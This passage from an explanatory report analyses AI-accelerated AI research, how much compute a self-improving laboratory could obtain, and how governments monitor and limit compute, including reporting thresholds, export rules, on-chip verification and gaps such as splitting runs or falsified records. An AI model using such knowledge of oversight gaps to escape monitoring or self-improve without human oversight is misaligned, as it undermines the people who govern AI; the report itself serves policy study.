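His view has some independent support, because the alternative requires a large gain in productivity. If hardware and software each provided half of Anthropic's earlier progress and hardware's contribution stayed the same, a total pace 1.9 times the earlier one means that software progress became 2.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, labour alone would have had to grow about 6.5-fold to do that. If labour and compute grew together, each would need to rise only 2.8-fold beyond its previous trend.

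A 6.5-fold gain is below the employees' figure of 12 but above most other estimates. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from this, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. Greenblatt thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely when he wrote *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* for Redwood Research. Both estimates concern earlier models than the 12-fold figure does, so the true gain by October could have been higher.

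Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. OpenAI's tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, but most of those tokens evidently didn't replace human work one for one. If labour had risen as much, Greenblatt's formula would give a 14-fold speed-up from labour alone, and there is no sign of anything close to that. The 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher is about what would follow from Tadepalli's argument if AI made those researchers 1.6 times as productive, which is within the range of 1.4 to 2 in METR's survey of technical workers. But the count of experiments doesn't account for their size, so compute per researcher may have grown by more or less than 1.6-fold.

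How we divide credit for faster progress between AI and compute matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) believes the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the cause plausibly be AI automating research rather than more compute or other inputs. Tadepalli's argument makes the second condition hard to apply. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made experiments more valuable, AI caused the purchase, but the speed-up also depended on the chips.

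Tadepalli favours restricting research compute. To judge the effect of a restriction, it is useful to consider a laboratory that gets the same AI help but no extra chips. Suppose labour and experiment compute at Anthropic both grew 2.8-fold beyond their earlier trends, making software progress 2.8 times as fast and total progress 1.9 times as fast. If experiment compute had stayed on its old trend, software progress would have become about 1.8 times as fast and total progress about 1.4 times as fast.

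## How much additional hardware could a self-improving AI use, and how soon?

When AI makes research faster, extra chips become more valuable to the laboratory that runs it. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped serving customers and used all its chips for research and training, it would have at most about twice as much compute for that work. At recent growth rates, buying enough chips for a tenfold increase takes around two years. A much larger increase would require many more chip factories and power plants.

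### Chips that now serve customers

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which covers the prospectus the company filed in October for its stock market listing. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, free access to Claude took at most $0.64 billion, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Cutting off all paying and free users would therefore have raised the compute for these uses by a factor of about 1.5 (8.95/5.93). A year earlier the factor was 1.9, because users took a larger share.

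Using 1.5 times the training compute adds 1.6 to 2.7 ECI points, based on the two slopes estimated earlier. The best models have recently gained that much every six to ten weeks. To get the extra compute, Anthropic would have given up $16.3 billion of revenue over six months. About two thirds of that revenue was left after the costs of serving, partner fees and marketing.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so its factor was about 2.

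If final training runs take only 10% of research compute, as in the 2024 estimate for OpenAI, a single run could grow tenfold by using the rest, and about twentyfold by also using the chips that serve customers. But this would stop all experiments, and the next run couldn't be any larger.

### Chips that other companies use

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months. The table shows how much compute each of five leading developers would have gained by taking over all the running chips.

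| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Growth if it had all 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 9 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 13 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 26 times |

These are rough estimates, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 38% of the running chips. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, image generators and models from smaller developers. A laboratory that wants those chips has to outbid their current users.

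Anthropic has shown how quickly a rich buyer can rent more hardware. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Renting this and part of a second site costs up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second. Higher prices may explain some of the increase, since Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year.

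AI companies could fairly soon run out of room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's stock of chips.

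### How fast the stock grows

If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, a tenfold increase takes 12 × ln 10/ln *g* months.

| What grew | Growth per year | Months for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, 2023 to 2025 | 4 times | 20 |
| World stock of AI compute, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 23 |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 30 |

Epoch AI's estimate that the stock grew 3.3-fold a year includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year. The October 2026 update to Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts sales growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will fall towards 2.5-fold a year too, so the next tenfold increase will probably take closer to 30 months than 23.

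Even so, the stock has grown faster than some well-known forecasts predicted. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that it would grow 2.25 times a year through 2027, with chips getting 1.35 times better and factories making 1.65 times as many each year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which was more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

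### Is there a hardware overhang?

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software. The idea dates to at least 2012, when Sotala used the term and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published a chapter that LessWrong cites on the subject. If a new program needs only a small fraction of the available hardware, its owners can copy it onto many machines almost at once. But if the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI will be expensive and therefore rare.

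Frontier developers don't have large reserves of idle chips. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with customers wanting more than it could supply. Copies of a new model therefore have to displace something else, such as an older model or another company's work.

Some writers use "overhang" differently. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* uses it to mean the gap between how much intelligence people first get from a given amount of compute and how much an AI could get from the same compute after improving the software. This gap can be large even when every chip is already in use.

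### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess offers a way to measure this second kind of overhang. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020), the blogger hippke tested how little hardware a modern program, Stockfish 8, would need to play as well as Kasparov. The test used 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish and older programs or slower versions of itself. The slower versions examined fewer positions per game, as they would on a slower computer with the same thinking time.

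Stockfish scored about 3,400 on the Elo scale at full speed. Slowed to 68 million instructions per second, it scored 2,850, which was Kasparov's level. A good home computer from 1994, with an Intel 486 processor, ran 70 million instructions per second. With better software, a desktop machine could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him. hippke puts the overhang at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

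The test somewhat overstated what the old machines could do, because hippke didn't reduce the memory to what they had. Stockfish's advantage shrank on even slower computers, since a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm. No one could have used the overhang in 1994, because the program didn't exist yet. Its developers later refined it with huge numbers of test games on much faster computers, so part of the compute that good software saves during play was used to develop it.

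If the training efficiency of language models triples every year, a gain of 100 to 1,000 times will take four to six years. A self-improving AI might get there sooner, but the gains in chess don't show that every field allows gains this large. Fichte and colleagues (2020) compared programs that solve logical puzzles. By Gwern's summary, performance had improved about 2.5-fold since 2000, with slightly more of the gain coming from software than from hardware.

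Neural networks also adapt less well to old machines. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program based on a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s computer. A larger network might not have run at all. Similarly, the world's ordinary laptops and phones add very little to the hardware available to an AI that needs fast chips with a lot of memory.

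### Why a scattered stock is worth less for training

Even among AI chips, location matters, because the chips in a training run must repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model, which requires fast links. Suppose two distant sites train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange two bytes per parameter after each step. Those 2 terabytes would take 16 seconds to send over a link that carries a trillion bits per second. If the calculation takes 10 seconds and can't overlap with the exchange, the chips are idle 62% of the time. Exchanging adjustments only every hundred steps would cut this to under 2%, but each site would work with outdated information about the other, which can make training less effective.

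A laboratory that keeps a training run at one site can use only a small part of the world's AI chips. The Amazon data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest known for a time. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. But the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Scattered chips are much more useful for running many copies of a model or many small experiments, which don't require fast links between sites.

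Older chips lose value too. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, counts as about a third of an H100. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chip designs typically stop being used for frontier training 3.9 years after release. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, performs roughly three times as many calculations per watt as the A100, so a laboratory that is short of electricity has good reason to replace old chips even if they still work.

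Measuring chips by arithmetic speed can also understate how much they add to the capacity to run models. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity also includes memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 18 months for running agents and 29 months for arithmetic. If an AI improves mainly by running more copies of itself, its available capacity may therefore grow faster than the usual figures indicate.

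### What slows new supply

Chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest step. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features on them. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which may have been the tightest limit in late 2025. That December, an executive at Micron, one of the three, called the mismatch between demand and supply the worst in 25 years. More chip factories would not help much without more memory.

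The chips then need power. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts, and the New Carlisle site has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The risks Anthropic lists include delays in grid connections, permits, legal challenges and shortages of chips and equipment, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports.

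These limits force laboratories to order early. Anthropic links the recent jump in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion of deals in the prospectus, with terms running as late as 2036. Once delivered, the five largest would together cost an average of $103 billion a year, nearly six times Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026. Anthropic has therefore already arranged a severalfold increase, but much of it is years away. SpaceXAI's capacity is one of the quickest additions, as the company expects to deliver all of it in December 2026, but it is also one of the least secure, because from early 2027 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

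Money limits how much hardware even a company as rich as Anthropic can buy. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion in June 2026. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $131.7 billion would have bought about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Industry-wide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US output. If the leading laboratories absorb most of the world's AI compute and still want to quadruple theirs every year, this spending would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

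Revenue from AI can help pay for more hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their model. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But the loop depends on having chips to serve customers, so it weakens if a laboratory moves those chips to research.

### AI that designs and builds chips

AI could also remove some of the supply limits. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes two feedback loops that are slower than the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips then run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories, as well as the mines and transport that supply them.

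| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone could sustain acceleration | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 with energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops get higher odds because their returns look better. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of compute per dollar. For production, the argument is that doubling the number of robots doubles how many robots and factories they can build, and that output more than doubles if the robots also improve their own design. The odds don't account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

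A better chip design raises total computing power gradually because it improves only new chips. Suppose the stock of computing power would normally triple in a year, from 1 unit to 3. If every new chip is twice as fast, the stock reaches 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 units, a gain of 67%. If the stock would normally grow by only 10% a year, the same design would add just 9% in the first year. The chip technology loop is therefore much stronger while the industry is expanding quickly.

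Neither loop is likely to be fully automated soon. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because chip engineers learn much of their craft from one another, outside AI labs, and run physical experiments. Automating chip production would also require very capable robots, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

### How far away are the physical limits?

Multiplying the room for growth in the three loops gives a factor of 10^23 in effective compute. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would raise this to 10^32. If the recent relationship between effective compute and capability continued, a factor of 10^23 would bring about eight jumps in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Nobody has tested that relationship over anything like this range.

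More than half of the 23 orders of magnitude come from software, for which Davidson and Houlden give a range of 10^6 to 10^16. Hardware accounts for a factor of 10^11 on Earth.

The estimate for chip technology rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses 700 watts for roughly 10^15 operations per second, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, about 240 million times the limit for one bit. If each operation erases 240 bits, chips could become about a million times more efficient, which agrees with Forethought's figure. Computing methods that avoid erasing bits could in theory go further, but Forethought expects the current kind of chip to improve only about 100-fold. Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that pace, a 100-fold improvement would take 14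 years and a million-fold improvement 41.

The production figure would require an unprecedented industrial expansion. AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025. Starting from 30 gigawatts, a 10^5-fold expansion with equally efficient chips would use 3 million gigawatts. That is about 150 times humanity's current rate of energy use, and nearly 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

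Forethought finds it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so. As support, Davidson and his co-authors point out that fruit fly populations, and so the number of fruit fly brains, can double within days. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that general-purpose chips might take longer to make. The comparison shows that some kinds of computing hardware can be copied quickly, but it gives little evidence of how soon factories could do it.

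The exact values of these limits matter little for the next decade. Even if the total room for growth were a million times smaller than Forethought's estimate, effective compute could still grow tenfold every year for 17 years before reaching the limit. The time it takes to build factories and power supplies will slow growth long before then.

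## Why is compute easier to monitor and limit than other inputs?

The chips for a large training run need a building the size of several football fields and as much electricity as a town. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with access can copy unseen. Governments have therefore begun to base AI rules on compute. They can count chips and large training runs fairly well, but they usually can't see what the chips are calculating.

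### Four properties

The standard argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that large-scale AI compute is detectable, excludable (its owner can stop others from using it) and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is highly concentrated. They also rate the other inputs to AI, and the trained model itself, on the same properties:

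| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but they reflect large physical differences. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 of the chips need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. An algorithm itself draws no power, and a researcher can memorize it and take it to a new employer.

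Anyone who wants to use a chip must own or rent it, and the owner can disconnect it. While one customer uses its full capacity, nobody else can use it. Copying a file, however, leaves the original in place, and its owner can't recall the copy. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Laboratories keep many of their algorithms secret, but one leak can end the secrecy permanently. If a hacker breaks into a cluster, its owner can remove the hacker and regain control of the chips.

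Chips also come in standard models with known speed, memory and bandwidth. Skilled people are much harder to measure. A headcount doesn't reflect differences in ability, and citation counts favour older researchers and certain fields. Governments have good reasons, too, not to track and restrict people as they would machines.

The supply chain gives governments a few places to act. Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, Sastry and colleagues point to chip design, where Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and to the handful of large cloud companies. New suppliers can't easily replace these companies. ASML's most advanced machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But this concentration mainly helps governments that have authority over the companies. Controls also give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains, which would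 slowly weaken the advantage.

Sastry and colleagues think monitoring how people use finished models is necessary but not enough, because one copy of a model needs few chips, and thieves can run a stolen copy wherever they like. Training the model takes far more hardware, usually in one place, so regulators are more likely to notice it.

### What outsiders can see

A chip maker can tell from its sales records who bought how many chips of each type, but not where the chips went after a resale or what anyone did with them. Singapore-based Megaspeed, for example, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry that would track each chip from owner to owner.

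Cloud providers track how much compute each customer uses because they bill for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains that a provider can see how many accelerators a customer uses, for how long, and how they are connected. A customer who uses tens of thousands of them on a fast network for months is probably training a large model. The provider can calculate an upper bound on the run's compute without seeing the data or the code. But a customer can split the work between providers, and some AI developers own their cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that providers also verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules.

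Building permits, grid connections and satellite images show where a data centre is and roughly how many chips it can power. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). An owner could still hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant. Even at a known site, the building and its power supply don't show which models the chips are training, or whether they are doing AI work.

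The developer's own records give the most accurate estimate of the compute used in a training run. They include the size of the model, the number of training tokens and logs of chip use. A regulator can check these records against each other and against the electricity bill. Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates by different methods can differ by a factor of two, but that a difference of more than a factor of ten would suggest false reporting. Because a developer could carefully falsify the figures so that they match, or leave out a run altogether, Erben and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers.

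For self-improvement, the biggest gap in monitoring compute is in experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting of how much compute laboratories give to AI-directed experiments.

### How to count a training run

Regulators can estimate a run's compute from the model and its data, or from the hardware. The first method is the 6*ND* formula from the scaling-law studies, with *N* counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token. The second is

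compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, typically 20% to 60%.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first method gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 in several other laws. Erben and colleagues also report a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25.

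Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would together do 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and finish the run in 68 days. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 179 days. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the 68 days could rule out a run above 10^26, because even at full speed the chips would have done only 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

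Deciding which compute to count is harder. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded examples. Developers need not count exploratory research, failed experiments in data generation, or the training of a larger model from which they distil a smaller one. A small model can therefore stay below the EU threshold even if it was distilled from one far above the threshold. The guidelines also accept estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a run reported at 8 × 10^24 operations could be just over the threshold.

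### The law in December 2026

Some of the main thresholds apply to the compute used to make one model, while the US export rule applies to how much computing power a customer can use at once.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in training | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
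| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; some duties also require revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Model transparency reports and incident reports, generally within 72 hours; larger companies also register and publish safety frameworks | From 1 January 2027 |
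| US export rule | 12 million units of processing performance for companies from China and other restricted countries | A licence to supply the data centre with advanced chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| China's draft controls | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten | A licence to export a model's core technology | Draft; interim registration in force since 16 October 2026 |

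None of these thresholds caps the size of a training run.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

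New York counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter for self-improvement because a laboratory can use a model for research long before releasing it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that a similar Illinois law will add independent audits from the start of 2027.

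The US export rule closes a gap in earlier controls, which covered where chips went but not who used them over the internet. Remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Singh (2026), *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The rule's threshold of 12 million units equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 13 months to do 10^25 operations and nearly 11 years to do 10^26, so the rule applies even to customers far too small for a frontier training run.

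A supplier must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the government presumes the supplier knew a licence was necessary, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes. It requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removed an earlier, unenforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models.

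The US has loosened some chip export controls as well as tightening others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to US customers.

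China's draft rules restrict the export of weights, source code and training methods, but don't limit training at home. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and that the largest used about 2 × 10^25. Four have passed the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. The parameter threshold matters because many Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model with 2 trillion parameters uses 50 billion for each token, its training takes a fortieth of the compute it would take if it used them all. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through an app or a programming interface without an export licence, according to the commerce ministry's statement in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026).

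### Checks built into the chips

Chips could provide some of the missing information. To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would have to sign its reply with a secret key that its owner can't extract, or a different machine could answer in its place. This check would help catch smuggling, but it wouldn't reveal who was using the chip remotely or for what.

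An international agreement to limit training would need stronger checks, because each country would want proof that the others were complying but wouldn't want to reveal its own secrets. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal in which chips log their activity, inspectors regularly check the logs, and governments track chips through the supply chain. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a secret training run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling works only if inspectors know about all the chips and nobody can fake the logs.

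Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that can connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, which would make very large clusters impractical. Another idea is to require several parties to approve a large run before the chips will perform it.

Registries and reporting rules need mostly law and administration, but full verification in hardware needs technology that Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 was not yet available. Once it is available, the rapid growth of the chip stock would help it spread. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the technology, older chips would provide at most 40% of the world's AI compute after one year and 16% after two.

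### Objections

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. This is already a problem, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, according to an Anthropic statement reported by IT之家. Growth in compute causes the opposite problem, because more unremarkable models cross a fixed threshold each year. Erben and colleagues suggest setting thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a permanent expert body to adjust them. That seems sensible for overseeing the leading companies, but dangerous capabilities would still spread to models below the threshold.

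Small training runs can also be dangerous from the start. Sastry and colleagues give the example of specialised military models, which may need little compute. Training thresholds don't count the compute used to run a finished model, even though longer reasoning and more copies can make it much more useful. Regulators therefore need to test capabilities too, which the EU's power to designate smaller models allows.

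Ordinary people should lose little privacy if the rules cover only very large users. One H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 800 years to do 10^25 operations. Companies face a greater risk, because monitoring could expose trade secrets, and some cloud providers compete with the AI developers who rent their chips. Erben and colleagues prefer counting chips and hours partly because it reveals less than asking for a model's design and data. Checking who owns each customer is more intrusive, and the US threshold of about 750 chips subjects fairly small businesses to these checks.

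Control over compute can also concentrate power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organizations that control compute also decide what gets built and evaluated. A few companies already hold much of that power. Regulation could move some of it to governments, or entrench those companies if no one else could afford to comply. The danger depends heavily on the measure. A reporting rule gives officials information, while a remote off-switch would let them, or anyone who hacked the system, stop other people's work. Requiring several independent parties to approve its use would reduce that danger but make it harder to respond quickly.

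## Which uses of compute would a limit have to cover?

A limit on the size of training runs would leave much of a self-improving laboratory's work unrestricted. Its staff and AI agents could still test ideas for the next model and find ways to use the permitted compute more efficiently. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published different proposals for what developers should limit.

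| Limit on | What it mainly slows | What it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Growth of the largest models | Better algorithms and the experiments that find them |
| Pretraining loss | Better pretraining, through more compute or better algorithms | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Research compute | Tests of new ideas and the AI agents that propose them | More efficient use of each chip |
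| Use of new models in research | Each round of self-improvement | Progress made with older models |

### The size of a training run

Outsiders can check a cap on training-run size fairly easily, but the cap does little if the leading models need less compute than regulators expect. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate how much compute Claude models need. According to IT之家, he said most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He credited many recent gains to better algorithms. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Willison (2025) had earlier included a note that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't count as a model of the 10^26 class, and that its training bill was only some tens of millions of dollars.

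The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He guesses that the company's next big run will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If so, a cap at 10^26 would cut that run to a fifteenth of its size. The slopes estimated earlier imply that the resulting model would score 11 to 18 ECI points lower, a loss of roughly a year of progress at the recent pace.

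Anthropic has concluded that 10^26 is too high a threshold for oversight. It supported that figure in California's SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants rules to be based partly on what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

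These are good reasons to start reporting and testing at 10^25. A cap at that level would be much harsher, since it would have ruled out Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

A cap also needs a definition of a single training run. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting a new one. If each continuation counted separately, a developer could exceed any cap by splitting the training into several runs that each stay under it. The count therefore has to include all the compute that has gone into a model since its first training step, and probably also the compute used to train any larger model the developer distilled it from.

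A limit on final training runs would not cover experiments, even if it defined those runs carefully. Final runs reportedly took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a cap halved that share, a laboratory with the same split would have 95% of its research compute available for experiments, and it could use all of it to look for algorithms that do more within the cap.

### Pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes shared limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so limiting the loss also limits perplexity. Developers would promise not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone the essay suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI's written reasoning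 for signs of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's loss on its main test data fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's, probably because OpenAI measures them on its own code, which is easier to predict than web text. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI's staff had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. The typical probability a model gives the correct token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the model that solved the mathematics problems, and would reach about 50% at the loss Pachocki describes.

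Pachocki gives two main reasons for choosing loss. The first is that benchmarks become useless once models reach high scores, whereas loss has stayed informative since GPT-2. The second is that AI might soon find better pretraining algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027, as suddenly as it began to solve mathematics problems. Such algorithms would give better models for the same compute, so a cap on run size would not restrict those gains, but a limit on loss would. For this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a much better basis for a limit than compute.

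Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but an inadequate limit by itself, because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家 reports his figures for four OpenAI models:

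| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

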